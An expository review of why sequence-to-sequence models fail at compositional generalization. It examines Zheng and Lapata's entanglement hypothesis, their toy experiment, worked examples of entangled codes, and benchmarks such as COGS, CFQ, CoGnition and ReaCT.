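# Entangled representations and compositional generalization in sequence-to-sequence models

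## Sequence models, new combinations and entangled representations

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that turns one sequence of symbols into another. A familiar use is machine translation, such as from English to French. Another is semantic parsing, which turns a sentence into a formula representing who did what to whom. Such models can score almost perfectly on sentences that resemble their training data and still make mistakes when the same words and phrases are combined in new ways. In those cases they lack compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of parts that all occurred in training.

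Researchers still disagree about why sequence-to-sequence models lack compositional generalization. One explanation is that the vectors a network computes between input and output mix pieces of meaning that should stay separate. Zheng and Lapata (2021) argued for this explanation in *Disentangled Sequence to Sequence Learning for Compositional Generalization* and called such vectors "entangled".

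### From sentence to hidden states to output

The standard design is the Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. The original version has an encoder that processes the input sequence and a decoder that generates the output sequence.

The encoder starts by cutting the sentence into tokens, which for present purposes are words. It looks up a learned vector for each token and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (six in the original, with 512 numbers per vector). The main operation in each layer is attention, which lets every token draw on the others. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, turns the resulting scores into weights that add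 up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. Stacking the queries, keys and values into matrices Q, K and V gives

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. The layer adds the result to the token's old vector, and a small network then processes each token separately before the next layer does the same again.

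A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, and the numbers in it are the activations of individual units. After one layer, the hidden state of "table" already depends on the rest of the sentence. Attention adds this context because the model has to represent which table is meant and what is on it, but attention can also introduce entanglement.

The decoder writes the output one symbol at a time. At each step it attends first to the symbols it has already written and then to the encoder's final hidden states, which provide the keys and values for the decoder's queries. It uses the result to compute a probability for every possible next symbol.

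The encoder runs only once per sentence, so the decoder reads the same source encodings at every output step, though it averages them with different weights each time. Zheng and Lapata point out that these encodings must therefore contain everything that any output symbol will need. In "the cake on the table in a house", the hidden state of "table" must contain the information the decoder needs to write both that the cake is on the table and that the table is in a house.

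Most current language models have no separate encoder. Serret (2026), in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*, describes how GPT-style models keep only a decoder, with a mask that lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden states of the input still cannot change once the output begins, so the point about shared encodings also applies to these models.

### New combinations of familiar parts

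Suppose the training data include "A boy ate the cake on the table in a house", paired with its formula, and also include the verb "like" in other sentences. The model must then parse "A boy likes the cake on the table in a house". In the notation that Kim and Linzen (2020) devised for *COGS*, a set of test sentences, the formula for the first sentence contains `eat.agent(x2, x1)` and `eat.theme(x2, x4)`. The numbers are word positions counted from zero, so `x2` refers to the act of eating, `x1` to the boy who eats, and `x4` to the cake he eats. The correct formula for the new sentence has `like` in place of `eat` and is otherwise the same. Anyone who knows the verb and understands the first sentence can work this out easily.

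Lexical generalization means handling a known word in a known structure where that word did not occur during training. In structural generalization, the structure itself is new. For example, "A boy ate the cake on the table in a house beside the tree" contains only ordinary words and prepositional phrases, but its third level of nesting is new to a model whose training sentences never nested such phrases more than two deep.

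Lexical cases also differ in difficulty. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, revive a scale that the philosopher Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. The lowest level, weak systematicity, only requires a model to handle words in grammatical positions where they appeared in training. Strong systematicity requires it to handle them in new positions, including inside embedded clauses. Parsing "The baby liked the hedgehog" is a harder test for a model trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject than for one trained on it as both subject and object.

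Lexical and structural generalization need separate treatment because models fail at them at very different rates. Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, trained T5, a widely used pretrained Transformer, on the *COGS* sentences. It averaged 97% on the 18 lexical test types and scored 0%, 0% and 9% on the three structural ones. Sentence length cannot fully explain the structural failures, because in one of the structural types the test sentences are no longer than the training sentences. An account of compositional failure could be right about one kind of generalization and wrong about the other.

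### The systematicity debate

The question of whether neural networks can handle new combinations of familiar parts predates sequence-to-sequence models. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that people who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this property of thought systematicity and argued that neural networks could not explain it. A symbolic system stores the first sentence as a relation with two slots, so it can represent the second by swapping the names. A neural network is not guaranteed to represent John, Mary and loving as separate parts.

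Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, make the charge precise with a language of four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table with four entries handles this language perfectly, but a table with three entries would have worked just as well, so the table doesn't explain why every speaker should have all four sentences. Perfect behaviour would therefore not have satisfied Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose argument was about representations. Vegner and colleagues complain that later researchers invoked this argument but built tests that measure behaviour. A model can also have well-structured representations and still fail such tests because a later component doesn't use them. The entanglement hypothesis is interesting partly because it traces a failure of behaviour to a specific fault in the representations.

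Lake and Baroni (2017) gave behavioural tests of compositional generalization their modern form in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They tested recurrent networks, which preceded the Transformer and read a sentence word by word, updating a hidden state at each step. The networks had to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, in a toy language of 13 words and 20,910 commands. When a random fifth of the commands were held out, the best network got 99.8% of those right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" only by itself, but on "run", "walk" and "look" in all their combinations, and tested them on commands like "jump twice". The best of 180 network designs got 1.2% right.

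The same treatment of "turn left" gave 90.3%, probably because the action of turning left also appears in the outputs for other commands, such as "walk left", so the training data still contained plenty of evidence about how it behaves in context. In a further test, on commands that needed longer action sequences than any in training, the best score was 20.8%.

Lake and Baroni also measured the similarity of two commands by the cosine between the encoder's final hidden states, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The nearest neighbour of "run" was "look", at 0.73, while the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. So the failure did come with an odd representation, though not an obviously entangled one. The representation of "jump" was unlike those of the other verbs because nothing in training had led the network to group them, not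 because something else was interfering with it.

The test was arguably unfair for the same reason, since a learner that has seen "jump" only in isolation may have no grounds for treating it like "walk". When Lake and Baroni added eight different composed "jump" commands to the training data, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it rose to 88.4%. The networks did generalize, but gradually, whereas a learner that had grasped the rule would need hardly any examples. A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), avoided the objection by recombining only words that the networks had learned well in training, and it confirmed the original finding.

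In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported that a Transformer could meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge after training on many small artificial languages. Goodale and Mascarenhas retested that model on 100 random strings from the grammar Lake and Baroni had used. It was always right on 51 strings and always wrong on 25. On the other 24, whether it was right depended on which nonsense word was assigned to which meaning. It also could not learn a word meaning "repeat nine times", because its training examples had at most eight repetitions. Large language models generalize far more broadly than any of these small networks, but they are still unreliable on systematically new combinations of familiar parts, according to *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026).

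### What it is for a representation to be entangled

The idea of entanglement came from work on images, where it is easiest to see. A factor is a property of the input that can vary independently. In a picture of a single object, the factors might be shape, colour and position. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) describes a synthetic dataset with three shapes, 125 colours and a 32 by 32 grid of positions. It has 384,000 possible combinations but only 192 separate values to learn (3 shapes, 125 colours, 32 columns and 32 rows), so a learner that can recombine these values needs much less data than one that cannot.

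A representation, in the loosest sense, is any internal state that carries information about the input. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish this from two stronger senses, in which the information is in a format that later stages could use, or in which they do use it. The signal leaving the retina carries information about what object is in view, but the brain has to process the signal much further before that information is easy to extract. A readout is whatever extracts the information, either the later part of the same network or a separate classifier that a researcher fits to the hidden states. Researchers mostly keep such classifiers linear, because a powerful enough one could memorize the answer for each hidden state and would then reveal little about the representation.

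With these terms Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, can define compositional generalization without mentioning language. A readout learns to name each factor from a limited set of combinations, and must then name every factor correctly on all the others. (They also ask that its answers stay the same whichever suitable set of combinations it learned from.)

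The review *Representation Learning* (2012) set out the goal of "disentangling" the factors behind an image, such as the light, the shapes of the objects and the materials of their surfaces. A disentangled representation would store each factor separately and keep even those the current task did not need. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) describe an object that can move about a grid and change colour. If the representation is disentangled, a change of colour alters one part of the vector but not the parts for horizontal and vertical position. A representation is entangled if some part of the vector responds to more than one kind of change.

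Whether a representation is disentangled depends on what counts as a part. Suppose a network with two units represents a disc that is red or blue and sits on the left or the right. If unit 1 stores the colour and unit 2 the side, the representation is disentangled by any standard. In a second network, unit 1 stores the sum of the two factors and unit 2 their difference. Both units respond to both factors, but a linear readout can still recover either factor by adding or subtracting, whatever the combination. In a third network, unit 1 stores the colour, but unit 2 is positive for "right" when the disc is red and negative for "right" when it is blue. A readout that learned left and right from red discs will put every blue disc on the wrong side. People might call both the second and the third network entangled, but only the third has a problem with new combinations. *Challenging Common Assumptions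 in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) noted that the field had no single accepted definition of disentanglement, and whether entanglement predicts failure on new combinations depends on which definition a researcher picks.

For Zheng and Lapata, the factors in a sentence include the meaning of a word and the relation between two words. The relation between "table" and "house" in the example is the same whether or not the house is beside a tree, so its representation should stay roughly the same too.

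The analogy with images is imperfect because a picture of one disc has a fixed list of factors, while a sentence can have any number of relations. Uselis and colleagues concede that a list of factor values cannot record which attribute belongs to which object. Some dependence on context is also appropriate, since the meaning of "good" depends on the noun that follows it. Zheng and Lapata therefore ask only for relative invariance. Even for images, where researchers have tried hardest to show that disentangled representations help with new combinations, *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes the connection as unclear.

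Zheng and Lapata argue that a standard sequence-to-sequence model, which must predict every part of its output from one shared set of source encodings, learns hidden states in which a change in one factor disturbs the representation of another. In their account, when familiar parts appear in a new combination, these disturbed hidden states cause errors in the readout, which is one reason the model fails. Their evidence is a toy experiment and a modified model that re-encodes the source at every output step.

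## Stating the argument so that it can be tested

Zheng and Lapata's explanation starts with a fact about training data and ends with wrong outputs, and it needs several claims in between. Written out in order, they are:

1. The training data contain every value of every factor but only a few of the possible combinations.
2. The model makes all its predictions from one shared encoding of the input.
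3. As a result, the vector that represents one factor comes to vary with the values of the other factors.
4. On a new combination, that vector is unlike the ones from which the readout learned, so the readout gets the factor wrong.

If all four hold, entangled representations are one reason why the model fails on new combinations.

Li (2021), in *Concepts, Properties and an Approach for Compositional Generalization*, gives a formal version of the claim about coverage. Split the input into components X₁ to Xₖ and the output into matching components Y₁ to Yₖ. Each component value in the test has a probability above zero in training, while the test combination as a whole has probability zero. A model can still get the combination right if it has a conditional independence property, meaning that its prediction of each Yᵢ depends on Xᵢ and on nothing else. The probability of the full correct answer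 is then a product,

P(Y₁, …, Yₖ | X₁, …, Xₖ) = P(Y₁ | X₁) × … × P(Yₖ | Xₖ)

and training has already made every term in it high. Zheng and Lapata also treat this independence as the ideal, and their argument is about how a network comes to violate it.

A researcher can check the claims about coverage and sharing by inspecting the data and the architecture. The other two claims concern what happens inside the network, and Zheng and Lapata first tested them on an artificial task with 20 distinct training sequences.

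### The toy experiment

Each full input has five symbols, [e, r1, e, r2, e]. The symbol e stands for a thing, and r1 and r2 stand for relations between neighbouring things, such as "in" in "cat in house". r1 can be any of ten symbols, and so can r2. The network has to output a label for each relation. Every relation symbol has exactly one correct label, so two small lookup tables would solve the task.

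Ten of the training sequences have the same r1, which I'll write as `p`, followed by each of the ten r2 symbols.

The other ten are sequences of the form [e, r1, e], one for each r1 symbol. Training therefore covers all 20 relation symbols but only ten of the 100 possible pairs, and the test set is the other 90.

The network assigns each symbol a fixed random vector, then passes the sequence through a Transformer encoder, which produces hidden states h1 to h5. A small classifier predicts the first relation from the concatenation of h1 and h3, and the second from that of h3 and h5. Both predictions therefore use h3, the hidden state of the middle e, much as the predictions of all output symbols use a shared source encoding.

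Zheng and Lapata trained the network in three ways and measured how often it named the second relation correctly on the unseen pairs.

| What the network learns to name | Training sequences | Accuracy on the second relation |
|---|---|---|
| Second relation only | 10 long | 100% |
| Both relations | 10 long, 10 short | about 55% |
| Both relations, with markers | 10 long, 10 short | 97% |

The markers are a 1 or a 0 attached to each symbol. They read [1, 1, 1, 0, 0] when the question is about the first relation and [0, 0, 1, 1, 1] when it is about the second. The network encodes the sequence separately for each question, so h3 no longer has to serve both. With markers it also named the first relation correctly on every test pair. (Dangle, the model that Zheng and Lapata went on to build, applies the same idea to sentences that come without such labels.)

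The network without markers scored above the 10% expected from guessing, but far below the network that learned only the second relation, although both received the same test sequences. Zheng and Lapata reason that a change in r1 cannot be harmful in itself, since it did not reduce the accuracy of the network trained on one relation. They also rule out a spurious correlation between r1 and the second label. They conclude that learning both relations entangled the hidden states, so that a new r1 disturbed the representation of r2. But they report only accuracies for this experiment, so they are inferring the entanglement from the networks' behaviour.

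### Simplicity bias

Zheng and Lapata attribute the difference to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn the simplest function that fits the data. If only the second relation matters, a function that uses r2 alone is simpler than one that uses both symbols, so the network learns to ignore r1. If the network must name both relations, they argue, h3 has to hold information about both. Markers let the network ignore the irrelevant relation again.

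Their source for the bias is *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), which measures simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between two classes. In one of its datasets, one cut along the first coordinate separates the classes perfectly, while each of the other 49 coordinates needs four cuts to do the same. The trained networks relied entirely on the first coordinate. Shuffling its values across examples reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the others made almost no difference.

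The toy experiment doesn't quite fit this pattern. Shah and colleagues' networks ignored features that varied and predicted the label, whereas r1 stayed constant when the toy network learned only the second relation, so that network had no opportunity to learn either to use r1 or to ignore it. Shah and colleagues mention a closer precedent, in which networks became insensitive to features that carried no information about the label. The early evidence also came from partly artificial datasets, because researchers had no general definition of a feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, gave a rigorous definition and result, but only for networks much smaller than a Transformer.

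A bigger difficulty is that simplicity bias seems to predict success for the network that scored 55%. The simplest way to name both relations is to use one table of ten entries for r1 and another for r2, since a table of pairs would need 100 entries. *Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (2023) proves more generally that one-to-one mappings that translate each factor separately have much shorter minimal descriptions than typical one-to-one mappings that do not. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) works through a case with four objects and four possible outputs. Of the 256 mappings, 24 are one-to-one, and only 8 of those are compositional. These 8 have the shorter descriptions, which the thesis connects to faster learning.

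The same conclusion follows from the theory of Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They model a network as a compressor that minimizes

cost of describing the model + N × average excess cost of describing a label

where N is the number of training examples. With little data, a crude but short rule can win, and a more accurate but longer rule takes over once N is large enough to pay for its length. In the toy task the two lookup tables are short and also perfectly accurate, so there is no such trade-off to explain the errors.

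The network also doesn't have to store both relations in h3. It could store r1 in h1 and r2 in h5, and the classifiers would still have enough information. Li's different explanation for why gradient descent might not find this solution is that it follows the steepest direction of improvement, so it uses all the available information, including redundant information. On that account, r1 ends up in both h1 and h3 because both copies help to reduce the error early in training. Shah and colleagues saw nearly the opposite, with networks discarding redundant features.

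What counts as simple may also depend on the data. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that the training data determined whether language models favoured a rule based on word order or one based on sentence structure. Simplicity bias therefore supports the argument only weakly unless someone specifies in advance which function is simplest for the given network. The argument doesn't need simplicity bias, because researchers can measure whether the vector for one factor varies with another, whatever the cause.

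### Length as a rival explanation

The design of the toy experiment leaves another explanation open. Nine of the ten r1 symbols occur only in short sequences during training, so the network could learn that these symbols mean the sequence is about to end. In every test sequence, however, one of these nine symbols is followed by two more. The test therefore combines r1 with a new length as well as a new r2.

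Much the same objection applies to Lake and Baroni's "jump" test. The toy task is somewhat easier to defend, because the network only has to name r2, which it has seen in long sequences. But an r1 symbol that signals "nothing follows" could still disrupt how the network processes whatever does follow.

The networks that scored 100% and 55% differed in their training data as well as their targets, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of learning two relations either. When Zheng and Lapata trained a network on the second relation alone, they dropped the short sequences, which have no second relation. The network that scored 100% therefore never saw the nine other r1 symbols before the test.

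The run with markers is better evidence because it used all 20 sequences and still reached 97%, so the short sequences do not make failure inevitable. But the markers for the second relation only accompanied `p`, so the network processed that relation with r1 held constant, as in the run on one relation. The markers also label r1 as irrelevant, and the network is trained to ignore symbols marked 0, because r2 varies in the long sequences while the correct label for the first relation stays the same. The result shows that separate processing restores recombination in this task, but it does not show why recombination failed without it.

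Holding one factor constant during training is a recognized way to test for entanglement. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) trains a classifier on a task that does not depend on the first factor, using only samples where that factor is 1, and then tests it on samples where the factor has other values. That classifier learns from the outputs of another network, so its errors are evidence about those outputs. In the toy experiment, the encoder and the classifier learn together, so it is harder to tell where an error comes from.

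A better version of the experiment would put every r1 in a five-symbol sequence, with a neutral symbol in the r2 position where the short sequences now stop. If accuracy stayed near 55%, length could not be the explanation. Researchers could also show the short sequences, with a dummy label to predict, to the network that learns only the second relation, so that both networks see the same inputs. Repeated runs would help too, since Zheng and Lapata do not report how many layers the toy network had or how many random starts were used to obtain the 55% figure.

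### Three meanings of "entangled"

Even if a better experiment traced the errors to the hidden states, the word "entangled" would not identify the fault, because its meaning varies between papers. For instance, *Learning to Compose Representations of Different Encoder Layers towards Improving Compositional Generalization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes up Zheng and Lapata's argument but uses the word for a mixture of syntax and semantics in the encoder's top layer.

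Three senses of "entangled" matter for the argument. Unit mixing means that a single unit responds to more than one factor. Context dependence means that the vector representing one factor changes when other factors change. Interaction means that the representation of a combination of factors is not the sum of one contribution per factor. A representation without interaction is an additive code.

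A small example shows why the difference matters. Factors A and B can each be +1 or −1, and the combination (−1, −1) never occurs in training. Two networks, each with two units, represent the combinations as follows.

| A | B | Code 1: (A + B, A − B) | Code 2: (A + B − AB, A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| +1 | −1 | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| −1 | +1 | (0, −2) | (1, −2) |
| −1 | −1 (unseen) | (−2, 0) | (−3, 0) |

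A linear readout of A divides the plane of possible activations with a straight line and outputs +1 on one side and −1 on the other. Many lines separate the three seen cases correctly, and the maximum-margin readout uses the one farthest from the nearest case on either side. It is a reasonable model of a trained readout because, as Shah and colleagues note, gradient descent on linear networks converges to it when a line can separate the classes.

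Code 1 stores the sum and the difference of the factors, as one of the disc networks did, so it has complete unit mixing. It also has context dependence, because when A is +1 the vector is (2, 0) or (0, 2) depending on B. But the code is additive, since A always contributes (1, 1) or its negative, and B always contributes (1, −1) or its negative. The maximum-margin readout learns to answer +1 when the two activations add up to more than zero. Changing B moves the vector but leaves this sum at 2A, so the readout also gets the unseen case right.

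Unit mixing is harmless here because Code 1 is the tidy code (A, B) rotated, flipped and enlarged, and a linear readout can be rotated to match. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, draw the same distinction for brains. Rotation preserves the geometry of a representation, meaning the arrangement of its points, but changes which neurons respond to which variable.

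Code 2 adds an interaction, the product AB. The first unit now has the value 1 in all three seen cases, so a readout of A can only use the second unit. It learns to output +1 when the second unit is above −1. In the unseen case, (−1, −1), the second unit is 0, so the readout wrongly outputs +1. A readout of B also outputs +1, so together they decode the case as (+1, +1).

The network retains the information needed to identify A, because the rule that works for Code 1, a sum above zero, would also work in all four cases of Code 2. But nothing in the three seen cases favored that rule. The interaction and the missing combination together cause the error.

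Nor does every interaction cause an error. If the product has a weight k, so that the first unit is A + B − kAB, the maximum-margin readout gets the unseen case right as long as k is below √3 − 1, or about 0.73. Conversely, an additive code can fail if the two factors push the vector in opposite directions. The code (1, A − B) gives (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) the same vector, so no readout could tell them apart. (There are theorems about which additive codes do allow recombination, covered later.)

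*Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) uses two measures that distinguish codes like these. The parallelism score measures whether changing one factor moves the vector in the same direction whatever the values of the other factors. In Code 1, changing A from −1 to +1 adds (2, 2) for either value of B, so the score is 1. In Code 2, the same change adds (0, 2) when B is +1 and (4, 2) when B is −1, and the cosine between those vectors is 0.45. Cross-condition generalization performance is the accuracy of a readout of A that is trained with B fixed at one value and tested with B at the other. A maximum-margin readout scores 100% on Code 1 and 50% on Code 2, which is chance level.

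Neuroscientists look for interactions in single cells in much the same way. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* predicts each neuron's firing rate from two variables, then checks whether adding their product improves the prediction. Under this test, a neuron can respond to both variables without showing an interaction.

All these tests need the fourth combination. Any three vectors fit an additive code exactly, so the three seen cases cannot reveal the interaction in Code 2. The toy experiment's training set has the same limitation, because its long sequences contain only one r1. To find an interaction between r1 and r2, a researcher would have to run the trained network on the test pairs and examine its hidden states.

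### Which sense each claim needs

The claim about coverage is only about the data, so it does not depend on any sense of entanglement. The claim about a shared encoding does not either. It requires both factors to be recoverable from the same vectors, as they are in Code 1. Sharing an encoding therefore does not imply any harmful kind of entanglement, and whether it tends to cause one is an empirical question.

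Much of the evidence on that question goes against Zheng and Lapata. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) scrambled five underlying factors into a high-dimensional input and trained networks on one or more two-class classification tasks at once. With one task, the hidden representation collapsed onto one dimension. With eight tasks, a linear classifier trained on half of the factor space was more than 90% accurate on the other half. Training a shared representation on more tasks therefore made the factors easier to recombine.

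But the networks did not recover the factors when Johnston and Fusi divided the factor space into a grid and gave each cell a random label. Naming r1 and naming r2 differ from those random tasks because each depends on exactly one factor. By this evidence, learning both should have encouraged an additive code.

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, extended the result to networks that read sequences, including recurrent networks and GPT-2-style Transformers. The networks received noisy observations of a point in a plane and had to decide which side of each of several lines it was on. The researchers then froze the networks and trained a linear readout of the point's coordinates on three quadrants of the plane. In the fourth quadrant, the readout of the recurrent networks explained 96% of the variance, compared with 97% for a readout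 trained on all four quadrants. The layout is the same as in the worked example, and the same lesson about units applies because individual units in these networks responded to both coordinates.

Vafidis and colleagues also prove that a network that performs such tasks optimally must encode an estimate of the underlying factors, and that with common output functions a linear readout can approximately recover this estimate. The proof requires at least as many tasks as factors, decision lines that together cover every direction, and some noise in the input. The theorem does not apply to the toy experiment, because its symbols have fixed vectors with no added noise. Less formally, *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) reports that disentanglement, by standard measures, appears naturally when networks learn several tasks.

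Architecture also matters. Alleman and colleagues trained small networks to predict two binary labels jointly from four groups of inputs. Networks with the activation function tanh, which levels off for large positive and large negative inputs, learned hidden states that reflected the structure of the labels. In networks with ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, many units came to respond mainly to one of the four groups. A unit that responds to a single combination is a clear case of interaction. The original Transformer uses ReLU in the small network that processes each token, but these results come from networks with one hidden layer and may not carry over to Transformers.

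These results do not refute Zheng and Lapata, because Johnston and Fusi, like Vafidis and colleagues, trained their networks on the whole factor space and limited only the readouts' data. In the toy experiment, and in any test of compositional generalization, the network itself has never processed the missing combinations. The defensible claim is therefore that a shared encoding becomes entangled when the training data are also sparse. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) likewise expect entanglement to be most harmful where training examples are scarce. Their position paper, *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, draws its evidence from networks that each generate a single image, so it makes the idea more plausible but does not test it on language.

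If the vector for one factor varies with the other factors, the representation is context-dependent. This variation causes errors only if the interaction is strong enough to push the vector across the boundary that the readout learned, so evidence of context dependence alone does not show that it causes errors. With A at +1, changing B moves the vector by about 2.8 in Code 1 but only 2 in Code 2, so Code 2 looks less entangled on the training combinations, even though it is the code that fails.

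## Choosing test data in which only the combination is new

An interaction between factors shows up only on combinations that were missing from training, so the test data should contain such combinations and nothing else new. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli et al., 2019) gives two principles for choosing such data. Every part in the test set ("atom") should also occur in training, at as similar a frequency as possible, and the distribution of combinations ("compounds") should differ as much as possible between the training and test sets. For example, a model could train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then be tested on parsing "Who produced Inception?"

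### COGS and SLOG

Kim and Linzen generated *COGS* from a probabilistic grammar of English, which gave them full control over the contents of the training set. They sampled 30,000 sentences, using 24,000 for training and the rest for development and an ordinary test. They then added 140 isolated words with their meanings and 15 examples that each introduce an item otherwise reserved for the generalization test, such as "hedgehog" in "A hedgehog ate the cake", bringing the training set to 24,155 examples.

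The generalization set has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 types. Eighteen types are lexical, including nouns in new positions and verbs that switch from active to passive. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) compares these lexical types to filling fixed templates. The other three types are structural. One attaches a prepositional phrase to the subject ("The cake on the table burned") when training had such phrases only on objects. The other two nest prepositional phrases or "that" clauses to depths of 3 to 12, compared with 0 to 2 in training.

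Kim and Linzen's networks got 96–99% of the ordinary test sentences right but only 16–35% of the generalization set. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points across runs that differed only in their random seed, so a single run is not a reliable measure. The networks failed almost completely even at nesting depths of 3 to 5, which occur in ordinary text, and not just at depths like twelve, where people would struggle too.

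Three structural types cover little of English grammar. *SLOG* (2023) adds 17 more, again with 1,000 sentences each. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), six concern nesting depth, four put modifiers in new positions, six involve questions with words like "who" and "what", and one changes the role a noun plays inside its relative clause.

### CFQ and compound divergence

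*COGS* treats each combination as either new or not, whereas Keysers and colleagues measured how new the combinations in a test set are overall. Their dataset, CFQ, contains 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, each paired with a database query. A set of 443 rules generated the questions, and the dataset records which rules produced each one. The rules are the atoms, and the ways they combine are the compounds.

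Let pₖ be the frequency of item k in training and qₖ its frequency in the test set. The divergence between the two sets is

D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

which is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the sets have no items in common. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. A small case with two verbs and two films shows why the values differ.

| Combination | Training set A | Training set B | Test set |
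|---|---|---|---|
| directed Inception | 50% | 45% | 0% |
| produced Goldfinger | 50% | 45% | 0% |
| produced Inception | 0% | 5% | 50% |
| directed Goldfinger | 0% | 5% | 50% |

Each verb and each film appears in half of the questions in every column, so the atom divergence is 0 for both training sets. With training set A the compound divergence is 1. With training set B the sum is 2 × 0.05^0.1 × 0.5^0.9, or about 0.79, so the compound divergence drops to 0.21. An α of 0.5 would have given 0.68. The low α thus makes the result depend mostly on whether a test combination occurred in training at all, and much less on how often. (The real calculation also weights the compounds, so that overlapping ones do not count twice.)

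To build a hard split, an algorithm assigns questions one at a time to the training or test set, raising compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. The three maximum-compound-divergence (MCD) splits built this way have compound divergences of about 0.7. A Transformer that scored 98.5% on a random split averaged 17.9% on the MCD splits, despite having about 96,000 training questions. Across splits, compound divergence predicted accuracy much better (R² between 0.81 and 0.88) than the difference in length between training and test examples did (0.11 to 0.22).

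The MCD splits still don't fully control for length, because their training queries are on average only 73–84% as long as their test queries. Kim and Linzen also object that an MCD split need not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. A low score on CFQ therefore shows that recombination failed somewhere, but finding out which factors interfered with each other takes further analysis.

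Keysers and colleagues advise choosing a model's settings on a random split, because tuning on data that resemble the test set leaks information about which combinations to expect. The method does not require generated sentences. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) applies it to existing datasets by treating the symbols of the output as atoms, so that `longest(river)` is a compound of `longest` and `river`.

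### Tests that use more natural language

Li, Yin and colleagues (2021) introduced CoGnition, which tests translation from English to Chinese, in *On Compositional Generalization of Neural Machine Translation*. Its 216,000 sentence pairs come from short everyday stories. The generalization test puts new phrases into sentence templates taken from the training data. For instance, the training data includes "That winter, Taylor barely moved from the fire", and the test includes "That winter, the dog he liked barely moved from the fire". Each new phrase appears in five templates, making 10,800 sentences in total.

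*Categorizing Semantic Representations for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) explains the two error rates. The instance-level rate is the share of sentences in which the new phrase is mistranslated, and the aggregate-level rate is the share of phrases that are mistranslated in at least one template. In Zheng and Lapata's experiments, a standard Transformer had rates of 29.4% and 63.8%. Phrases that were mistranslated at least once were therefore mistranslated in about 2.3 of their five templates on average. The model could often translate a phrase in one sentence but not in another, as context dependence would predict, though a difficult template could have the same effect.

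SMCalFlow-CS consists of requests that people wrote to a calendar assistant, paired with programs. Its test requests combine skills that mostly appear separately in training. Zheng and Lapata (2022), in *Real-World Compositional Generalization with Disentangled Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, used the version in which training includes 6, 16 or 32 examples of such combinations. This kind of combination therefore isn't strictly new, and the dataset measures how few examples a model needs.

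The same paper introduced ReaCT, a German-to-English translation test whose new combinations come from naturally occurring text. The training data are the IWSLT 2014 corpus, and the test sentences come from the much larger WMT 2014 corpus. Zheng and Lapata first discarded every WMT sentence containing a word that occurs fewer than three times in the training data, which left about 1.3 million sentences.

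They then computed a compositional degree for each sentence. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and it counts as known if it occurs more than three times in training. The compositional degree is the smallest number of known n-grams that together make up the sentence, divided by the sentence's length, with punctuation marks counted as words. For example, if the known n-grams include x₁x₂ and x₃x₄x₅, the sentence x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ can be built from two of them, so its degree is 2/5 = 0.4. "But what can we do about this?" consists of "but" and one long known n-gram, so its degree is 2/8 = 0.25. "You have disabled your javascript!" needs five n-grams for six words, so its degree is 0.83.

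As a final filter on the 60,000 sentences with the highest degrees, Zheng and Lapata trained ten Transformers from different random starts and measured how much the models disagreed about each sentence. They dropped the 2,000 sentences with the most disagreement because those were mostly illegible, then sampled 3,000 from the next 18,000. "Please report all changes here" also has a degree of 0.83, but it was excluded because the models largely agreed on it.

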